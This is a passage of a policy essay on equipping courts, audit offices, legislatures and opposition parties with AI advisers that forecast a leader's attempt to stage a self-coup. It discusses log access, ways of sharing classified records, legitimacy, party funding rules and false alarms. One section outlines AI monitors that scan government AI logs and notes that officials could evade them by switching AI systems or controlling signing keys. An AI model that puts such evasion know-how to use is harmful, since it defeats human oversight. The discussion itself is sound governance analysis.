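If the office's adviser checks everyone's accounts every week, including the guard's, the official learns nothing from seeing the check, and the chance stays at 5%. The figures are invented, but an office that is able to check everything can hide its suspicions this way.

Several groups may be able to read the logs. If the executive hosts the adviser, its technicians can read them. A commercial vendor may keep copies and have staff review conversations that look dangerous, which may well include a question about how a president could stage a coup. The legislature's computing office may also have access, and it may answer to the majority's leaders.

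Forethought mentions that governments' contracts with AI companies often require the company to keep no data. A legislature or party could ask for the same terms. It would still want its own copy of the logs, to investigate leaks and to show later what the adviser had told it. A legislature could encrypt that copy so that opening it requires two keys, one from the majority and one from the minority.

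The law gives legislators some protection, but it may come too late. The US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause shields members, and sometimes their aides, from legal action over legislative work. The Congressional Research Service's *Who's Overseeing Whom* (2014) considered how the clause might apply to the CIA's search. A federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that FBI agents violated it when they searched a congressman's office without first letting him identify protected papers. Another appeals court disagreed and would withhold such papers from investigators only if the conduct under investigation was itself legislative work. Under either ruling, the protection would probably apply only if someone started a legal case, and by then the executive would have read the questions.

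Prosecutors may also skip the safeguards. Deese (2026) reported in *Jack Smith team reviewed texts involving 44 lawmakers* that Justice Department records show special counsel Jack Smith's team reviewed texts involving 44 members of Congress. The team had apparently bypassed a filter team, a separate group that removes protected material before investigators see it. But barring investigators from every legislator's messages would also protect a legislator who had joined a plot.

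American judges have no such clause. Courts have recognised a privilege for judges' deliberations, but it rests on case law and has limits. An opposition party mostly has the same protection as any private organisation. A prosecutor with a warrant could get the party's conversations with its AI adviser from the vendor, and a court could forbid the vendor to tell the party. If the party ran the adviser on its own server, the prosecutor would normally have to seek the conversations from the party, which could then object.

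### Four ways to share secrets

An institution that needs the executive's records could get access to them in several ways, and each gives away something different.

| Arrangement | What people outside the executive learn | What the executive learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared committee staff with their own secure computers | The full documents, for a few members and aides | Which documents the committee requested, and which aides can read them |
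| An AI auditor that works inside an agency | The answers to an agreed list of questions | The questions, and probably the answers |
| Government AI that alerts a court or committee | That a particular kind of event has happened | What sets off an alert, if officials can test the system |
| A published summary with a secret annex | The main findings for everyone, the evidence for a few | Whatever it reviews before publication |

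Cleared staff with their own machines get the most detail and reveal the least about their thinking. The worst failure would be a committee member from the president's party telling the president what the committee has found. It is hard to take away such a member's eligibility to receive secrets. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Roll Call (2021) that members keep it for as long as they stay in Congress, and expelling one from the House takes a two-thirds vote.

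A president could also delay the clearances of congressional aides he distrusts, because executive agencies carry out their background checks. The House doesn't allow interim clearances, so a committee would need to have enough cleared staff before a crisis began. Congress is partly responsible for the shortage of cleared staff. Golan Rodgers, a former chief of staff to a House subcommittee, argued in a memo for NPEC, a nonproliferation research group, that Congress has weakened its own oversight by restricting access to secrets. He wants every member to have at least one aide who can see them.

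O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could audit the executive's AI without revealing sensitive information. The same idea could apply to paper records. A committee and an agency would agree on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether any unit near the capital moved without a training order. The AI would read the secret files and return only the answers. Ten answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, situations, far too few to reconstruct a file. However, a single "yes" may still reveal a secret.

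An AI auditor fails if the agency removes the incriminating records before the auditor reads them. The agency could make such removal harder to hide by giving the committee a daily fingerprint of its files, a short string of characters computed from their contents. If someone later changed or deleted a file, the fingerprints would no longer match. This wouldn't catch a general's spoken order, or a false record that was in the files from the start. The plotters would also know the ten questions and could plan around them.

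Forethought proposes logging the government's use of AI comprehensively and treating the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Other AI systems could then scan the logs for suspicious behaviour and automatically alert a committee or court, without waiting for a request. Forethought thinks AI agents could be easier to audit than officials, because the agents write out their reasoning as they work.

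The president may be able to switch off such a system, so the committee could require it to send a signed message every hour and treat a missing message as an alarm. A technician who controlled the signing key could disable everything else and keep sending the messages, so the key should be in hardware the committee can inspect. Any alert should go to the chair and the senior minority member at the same time, since a chair from the president's party might ignore it. Officials could still avoid detection by moving the plot to another AI system.

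A published summary reaches the most people and best creates common knowledge, but the executive can delay it. The Senate committee approved its 6,300-page study of the CIA in December 2012 and published a redacted summary two years later. Courts can offer some remedy for excessive redaction. *Trump's DOJ could be sued over handling of Epstein files* (News From The States, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Congress passed a bill that would let people sue the Justice Department over some redactions in those files. The vote was 419 to 4 in the House and unanimous in the Senate. A lawsuit would still be too slow for an election six weeks away. A committee short of time could use only public facts in its summary, since these need no review, and keep the secret evidence for the annex.

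Details that would help an attacker also belong in the annex. If a court's staff discover that soldiers could keep the judges apart by closing two bridges, publishing this would tell plotters which bridges to close. But hiding every weakness has a drawback too, because legislators are less likely to fix a rule that nobody complains about. The Thüringen-Projekt published its scenarios for that reason, and the laws it examined were already public. A court could publish the change it wants, such as permission to hold hearings by video, without mentioning the bridges.

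## Legitimacy

The supporters of a president who has broken no law can ask who gave an audit office the right to plan against him. Unlike the president, who won millions of votes, the chief auditor was not elected. Opposition parties did win votes, but they also want to replace the president.

### An elected president and unelected auditors

A president can reasonably say that voters chose him to change how the country is run. New governments often break with custom, so an AI adviser that looks for departures from custom may flag many lawful reforms. If judges and auditors then prepare to resist those reforms, the side that lost the election could still get its way.

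An election gives a president particular powers for a fixed term, but not the power to extend that term. In many countries the same voters also elect the legislature. Constitutions let courts annul decrees and auditors read accounts, and courts and auditors can't do this well in an emergency unless they have thought about it beforehand. A forecast also doesn't reduce the president's powers. If the auditor's AI adviser puts the chance of a postponed election at 15%, the president can still do everything he could lawfully do before.

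This reply justifies preparation but not obstruction. An institution obstructs when it exceeds its powers or blocks something lawful because of what the president might do later.

| Institution | Preparation | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Checks the presidential guard's accounts under the rules it applies to every unit | Holds up the guard's lawful pay |
| Legislative committee | Asks why the brigade moved | Orders the commander to move it back |
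| Opposition party | Drafts a petition to file if a decree appears | Urges officials to ignore lawful orders now |
| Court | Tests how it would deliver an urgent order | Agrees in private to annul a decree that nobody has issued |

A legislature has more leeway and may cut the guard's budget simply because most members think it too large. That is an ordinary policy decision, and members shouldn't claim that an AI forecast forced it.

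Germany's government takes a much more restrictive view of what parliament may see. In *Stand der Prüfung der Förderfähigkeit der Desiderius-Erasmus-Stiftung nach dem Stiftungsfinanzierungsgesetz* (2026), a written answer to the far-right AfD, it refused to tell parliament how it was handling an application for public money. It argued that the separation of powers protects a core of executive responsibility. Citing earlier Constitutional Court rulings, it said that parliament's oversight generally covers only completed matters. It also said that it usually needn't release information that would let others share in decisions that only the government may make.

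Ministers need room to discuss options before they choose one. But if the doctrine that keeps those discussions confidential also covered a plan to postpone an election, parliament could examine the decree only after the president had signed it. No constitution gives an executive sole authority to break the constitution, so the doctrine shouldn't protect a plan to do so. However, outsiders may have to see the file to know whether a plan would break the constitution. Until they see it, they can still prepare from what they may lawfully see, since an opposition lawyer who drafts a petition isn't taking part in the minister's decision.

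An auditor should also ask whether she would take the same steps under a president she liked. Before an election, her office could publish rules that will apply whoever wins. For example, it could commit to examining any security budget that grows by more than 20% in the six months before a vote. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against coups while they don't know who will be in a position to seize power. A party that expects to win may still resist, but it would have a harder time calling the rule an attack on its president.

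### Judges who may have to try the case

A judge who has spent a month using an AI adviser to work out which crimes the president might commit is badly placed to try him for one. The president's lawyers would certainly question her impartiality, and American federal law requires a judge to withdraw from a case if people might reasonably do so.

The forecast could change the verdict. Suppose the evidence in court is three times more likely to arise if the president was plotting than if he wasn't. A judge who starts with a 5% estimate of a plot would end up at 14%, but one who starts at 30% because of her adviser's forecast would end up at 56%, and so think a plot more likely than not. The president would have had no opportunity to challenge that forecast. If the adviser based it on the same newspaper reports that lawyers later present in court, the judge would also be counting those reports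 twice.

A court could try to avoid this by leaving emergency planning to its administrators and giving the judges only the finished procedure, such as the address of a second building. The administrators could write one plan for a courthouse closed by a flood, a cyberattack or troops, so they wouldn't need to mention the president or accuse anyone.

This separation is hard to keep because a chief judge often supervises the administrators, and only judges can decide some questions, such as how many of them make a quorum. The judges could settle those questions with general rules for any time the building is unavailable. A retired judge who will hear no more cases could approve the rest of the plan. Judges would also have to follow the rule themselves, since separating the planners achieves little if a judge privately asks a chatbot about the president's intentions. Schneier and Sanders point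 out that any judge can choose to consult an AI while drafting an opinion and may have no duty to disclose it.

Even a careful court can't remove every conflict of interest. If a president's decree abolishes the court, all its judges have a personal interest in the case. Many legal systems let judges hear a case anyway when every available judge has the same conflict, since otherwise a president could avoid judgement by attacking the whole court.

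Separating planners from judges therefore solves most of the problem, if the judges give up forecasts about named leaders. Giving these up loses them little, because they already have to wait for someone to bring a case.

### Which parties count as the opposition

Public support for opposition parties raises a different problem, because somebody has to decide who gets it. In a post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked who would count as the British opposition and suggested that people might start a small party just to get access to the AI. He also wondered whether a tiny coalition partner from Northern Ireland could demand equal terms, and what to do about Sinn Féin, whose members refuse to take their seats in the British Parliament.

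Britain already gives opposition parties public funding, called "Short Money", for their parliamentary work, and similar rules could decide which parties get an AI adviser. The House of Commons Members Estimate Committee's *Consolidated list of provisions of the Resolutions of the House* (2026) sets out who qualifies. A party needs two members who won their seats for it at the last general election, or one such member and 150,000 votes nationally. A party founded between elections gets nothing, even if sitting members join it. Parties that refuse their seats get similar support under another name. If the same rules applied to AI advisers, a junior coalition partner would not qualify, because it isn't in opposition, and would have to ask for a share of the government's adviser.

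In the 2025/26 financial year, a party received £22,853.25 for each seat and £45.64 for every 200 votes. A party with 100 seats and six million votes would get about £3.65 million. A party with one seat and 150,000 votes would get £57,083 under the formula, but a guaranteed minimum raises this to about £132,000. At the prices assumed earlier, that would pay for an AI adviser's daily reading but not for a team to check its work.

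These shares are far from equal, and the leader of the largest opposition party gets another £1.06 million to run an office. Larger opposition parties also get more speaking time. After a minister's statement, the Speaker expects the main opposition's spokesperson to take no more than five minutes and the next party's to take two, according to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament.

Short Money also depends on the goodwill of the party in power. White's *Cutting the cost of politics?* describes a proposal by the Chancellor, the government's finance minister, to cut it by 19% and then freeze it for the rest of the Parliament. A government planning a self-coup would have more reason to cut the funding.

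The British rules for Short Money don't test whether a party is committed to democracy. Germany applies such a test to the foundations linked to its parties, which run seminars, award scholarships and do research, mostly with public money. The AfD's Desiderius Erasmus Foundation sought federal funding for 2018 to 2022 and received none.

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had violated the AfD's right to compete on equal terms. In the 2019 budget, parliament had given the other parties' foundations about €130 million in general grants without passing a separate law on who qualified. The court's *State funding of political foundations must be based on a separate act* (2023) explains that the grants affect competition partly because the foundations' research helps parties respond to daily politics with knowledge of longer-term trends. An AI adviser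 would do much the same, but faster. If the German government paid for advisers for only some parties, it would probably need a law with general criteria too.

The court allowed parliament to require lasting electoral support. It also accepted that protecting the democratic order can justify treating parties unequally, but it did not decide what this means for funding.

Parliament then passed a funding law. According to the text published by juris, a legal information service, for a foundation to qualify, its party must normally have entered parliament in at least three consecutive terms with enough members to form a parliamentary group. A foundation that has already received funding for two terms can keep it if its party misses one. The party must not have lost its own state funding. The foundation must also, taken as a whole, give assurance that it will support the democratic order and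 understanding between peoples.

The interior ministry alone applies this test. The AfD's foundation wanted about €18 million from the ministry's budget for 2026, Bewarder, Diehl and colleagues reported in *Innenministerium gibt Millionen für AfD-Stiftung vorerst nicht frei*. Several established foundations got their decisions on 18 May, according to Opposition24's *DES-Förderung* (2026), but in June the ministry still couldn't give a date for the AfD's. In September the foundation took legal action against the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, accusing him of perverting the law, Deutschlandfunk's *Streit um Förderung* (2026) reported. In late October Campact was still petitioning Dobrindt to refuse the funding, in *Kein Steuergeld für die AfD-Stiftung*.

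The ministry may just be careful. It had never checked this foundation against all the conditions before, and it gave 2.8 full-time posts to checking all the foundations. But the foundation's lawyer argues that the government has found a way to disadvantage it by waiting, according to Junge Freiheit's *Desiderius-Erasmus-Stiftung geht jetzt gegen Dobrindt vor* (2026). He writes for that newspaper, but he is right that the law sets no deadline. The foundation also cannot count on recovering money for lost years. In Bundesverfassungsgericht (2025), the Constitutional Court found that its 2023 judgment had created no enforceable duty to make back payments.

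A similar law for AI advisers would let a minister keep a rival party without one for a whole election campaign by not deciding on its application. The minister would have a strong reason to do this if his own side were planning to postpone the election. Someone outside the government should therefore make the decision by a set deadline, and the party should have temporary access until then.

There are models for this. In *Desiderius-Erasmus-Stiftung*, Semsrott and Jakubowski (2023) proposed making funding depend on support for human rights, as checked by independent academics. The European Union has one body assess a party and another decide the consequences. A committee of independent experts found serious breaches of EU values in the AfD's European alliance because of racist statements by Polish and Dutch allies, according to idowa's *Parteienfamilie der AfD droht Verlust von EU-Millionen*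 (1 December 2026). A separate EU authority now has to decide whether the alliance loses its status and up to €2 million a year.

It is less clear that an adviser should depend on a loyalty test at all. Verfassungsblog's *(Kein) Geld für die Desiderius-Erasmus-Stiftung* (2025) raises considerable doubts about whether the German clause respects equal opportunities and is precise enough to be lawful. Brandenburg's state parliament is preparing its own law on party foundations, and both the AfD and the BSW, a party that split from the Left, say they are at a disadvantage, according to Märkische Oderzeitung's *Landtag Brandenburg* (2026).

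A simpler rule would fund parties according to their votes and exclude only those that a court has already barred from state funding, which in Germany only the Constitutional Court can do. GFF, a civil liberties group, suggested a threshold of 1% of the vote for a similar law in Berlin. Under the simpler rule, taxpayers might help an anti-democratic party plan a power grab. But that party can already buy a commercial model, so a grant adds less to the danger than a minister's power to refuse grants would. A legislature can also fund a party's adviser without giving the party secret records.

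### Tools bought for defence and used for campaigns

In *Democrats need to start using AI to help save democracy* (The Hill, August 2025), law professor Kimberly Wehle argued that American democracy was unravelling under President Trump and that courts and oversight hearings had limited power to stop this. She doubted that the 2026 elections would change much even if Democrats won the House, and presented AI as another countermeasure. She may be right about the danger, but she addressed her appeal to one party, and a Republican could easily read it as a request for a better campaign tool.

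The companies that sell political AI also mix these purposes. Higher Ground Labs' *Using AI to defend and win in politics* combines the two in its title and describes tools for fundraising, writing social media posts and analysing conversations with voters. A panel described in the Ash Center's *AI on the Ballot* included the makers of a tool for finding donors and a tool for drafting fundraising emails, as well as the founder of a company for legislative work.

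In Britain, a party may use Short Money for research, developing alternative policies and scrutinising ministers, but not for campaigning, fundraising or recruiting members. An independent auditor must certify the spending every year, and a party that misses the deadline gets no more money until it complies. An auditor can confirm that a party paid for an AI subscription, but not what each question was for. A party that asks which legislators in the president's party are unhappy may be looking for 11 votes to end an emergency, or for seats to attack at the next election.

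Restricting the data would be easier. A contract could forbid a party to load voter files, donor lists or canvassing results into a taxpayer-funded adviser. *AI 101 for Political Campaigns*, by Train Dems, a group that trains Democratic campaigners, recommends using AI with this kind of material, including voter data and the addresses where volunteers knock. A reviewer could check which files a party had loaded without reading its questions. The party could still use AI to campaign through a second account that it paid for itself.

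Reviewing logs would expose some other abuses. Forethought points out that some misuse of AI is hard to distinguish from legal activity such as lobbying and may be visible only over many sessions, so it wants reviewers to consider patterns of use alongside each user's job. But if the government reviewed an opposition party's logs, it would learn the party's strategy. Instead, a reviewer accepted by both sides could read a sample after the election. This would be too late to stop any misuse, but the party could lose part of its next grant as a penalty.

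Equal allocation doesn't stop parties from misusing the analysis for campaigning, but it makes the misuse fairer because every party gets the same help. People may disagree about what "equal" means. If a party with 40% of the vote and one with 4% get the same grant, the smaller one gets ten times as much per voter, and a large party might split in two to collect twice. If grants are proportional to votes, the larger party gets ten times as much in total. A minimum plus a payment per vote, as in Britain, is a reasonable compromise. None of these methods helps a new party that hasn't won a seat.

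An adviser could also help a minority obstruct ordinary business, by writing thousands of amendments or a lawsuit against every decree. A legislature can limit amendments whoever writes them, and a court can dismiss weak cases quickly, so neither needs to police the adviser. Some campaigning and obstruction will remain. Germany's judges knew that the foundations' research helps parties compete, but they asked only for fair rules.

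### Warnings that frighten both sides

Cowen asked whether access to such an AI would make all coalitions more fraught and more fragile. The same could happen to relations between a government and its opponents. If each side has an adviser that estimates the chance of the other breaking the rules, a false alarm might lead one side to break them first.

Suppose a party gets 3 if both sides keep to the constitution, 2 if it breaks the rules first and 0 if it keeps to them while the other side seizes power. With q as the chance that the other side will break the rules, the party should keep to them if

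3(1 − q) > 2,

which means that q has to be below one third. In the earlier example of a fairly good adviser, an alarm raised the chance of a power grab from 1% to 11% in a calm country, but from 10% to 57% where people already had grounds for suspicion. An alarm would therefore push the party over the threshold only in the tense country, where a mistake would also do the most damage. An innocent government that hears about the alarm may then expect its opponents to act, and decide to act before they do.

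Preparation can have the opposite effect. Suppose the party trusts the courts and the legislature to undo most of the damage, so that it gets 1.5 instead of 0 when the other side breaks the rules. It should then keep to the rules as long as q is below two thirds, so an alarm of 57% no longer changes its decision. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a country should have working emergency procedures before it gives every party an adviser that issues warnings. An institution that receives an alarm could also question the other side privately before publishing anything, if there is time and asking won't help a plotter hide the evidence.

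Even without AI, warnings can harden each side's position, because each can treat the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. In Germany, the interior ministry asked the domestic intelligence service about the AfD's foundation in December 2025 and again in April 2026, and the law allows the service's findings to count in the decision on funding. A court in Cologne has barred the service, for now, from classing the AfD as confirmed right-wing extremist, according to Bewarder and colleagues' newspaper. The party's opponents see a warning from the service as a reason to withhold money, while the foundation's chair, Erika Steinbach, described the delay as state harassment.

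A leader may also use the planning as a pretext for dismissing a watchdog. If a newspaper prints an audit office's file on how the president could postpone the election, he can call the file evidence of a conspiracy and dismiss the auditor. Presidents have found reasons to dismiss watchdogs without any such file, so giving up the planning wouldn't keep an office safe. But the office can weaken the pretext if its staff write every document as if somebody will read it aloud in the legislature, refer to posts instead of named people, and include innocent explanations for the actions they examine. The office could also publish the rules that trigger an inquiry, so that a president would have to explain why a rule that applied to his predecessor shouldn't apply to him.

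### Four arrangements

A country could provide the advice through one nonpartisan office that serves everyone, through a separate adviser in each institution, through equal grants to parties, or by making good AI available to the public. Each option eases some of these objections and worsens others.

| Arrangement | Eases | Worsens |
|---|---|---|
| One nonpartisan office | Partisan misuse, public money for anti-democratic parties | The lack of a mandate, judges' impartiality, the risk of attack |
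| A separate adviser in each institution | The lack of a mandate, judges' impartiality | Fear, because several offices may raise alarms |
| Equal grants to parties | The lack of a mandate | Partisan misuse, public money for anti-democratic parties, fear |
| Wide public access | Disputes over which parties qualify | Fear, misuse that nobody logs, judges' private use |

A single shared office could refuse questions about campaigns, and no party would have its own account. Small and extreme parties could ask it questions without receiving any money. But an unelected office that warned everyone about the president would have great influence, and Cowen asked whether a powerful adviser might become a kind of "fourth branch" of government. If the office advised both the opposition and the court, it would be helping one side in a case and the judge deciding it. A hostile majority could also end the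 analysis for the whole country by closing one office, much as Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

With separate advisers, each institution can stay within its existing constitutional powers. The audit office looks at accounts, the committee prepares its questions, and the court limits itself to emergency procedures. A president would have to attack several of them to stop all the warnings. But more advisers can produce more false alarms, and the legislature's adviser may be useless to the opposition if the majority controls that adviser. Any group of members large enough to start an inquiry should therefore be able to use the adviser without the majority's permission.

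Grants to political parties suit a country whose legislature is unlikely to stand up to the president, because an opposition party answers to its own voters and has a motive to look for abuses of power. These grants also cause the most disputes over who qualifies, and they give each side an adviser that has a reason to suspect the other side of plotting. Cash is safer than a government-provided AI account, because a party with its own money can switch suppliers if its access is cut off.

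Public access avoids having to decide who deserves an adviser. It also fits Schneier and Sanders's view that democracies should use AI in ways that spread power. But the public can't see the brigade's orders, and plotters get the same tool. Anyone could publish an alarming forecast under an official-looking name, which may frighten people more than a careful notice from the audit office.

These arrangements can be combined. One combination would give the public access, provide separate advisers for the audit office and the legislature, with rights for minorities, and limit the court to emergency planning. This would avoid most disputes over eligibility and keep judges away from forecasts about a leader they may have to judge, but it would do least to reduce fear. Party grants would add the most where the president's party controls both the legislature and the appointment of auditors. A legislature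 in that position is unlikely to create them, so a country that wants them has to pass the law while parties still alternate in power.
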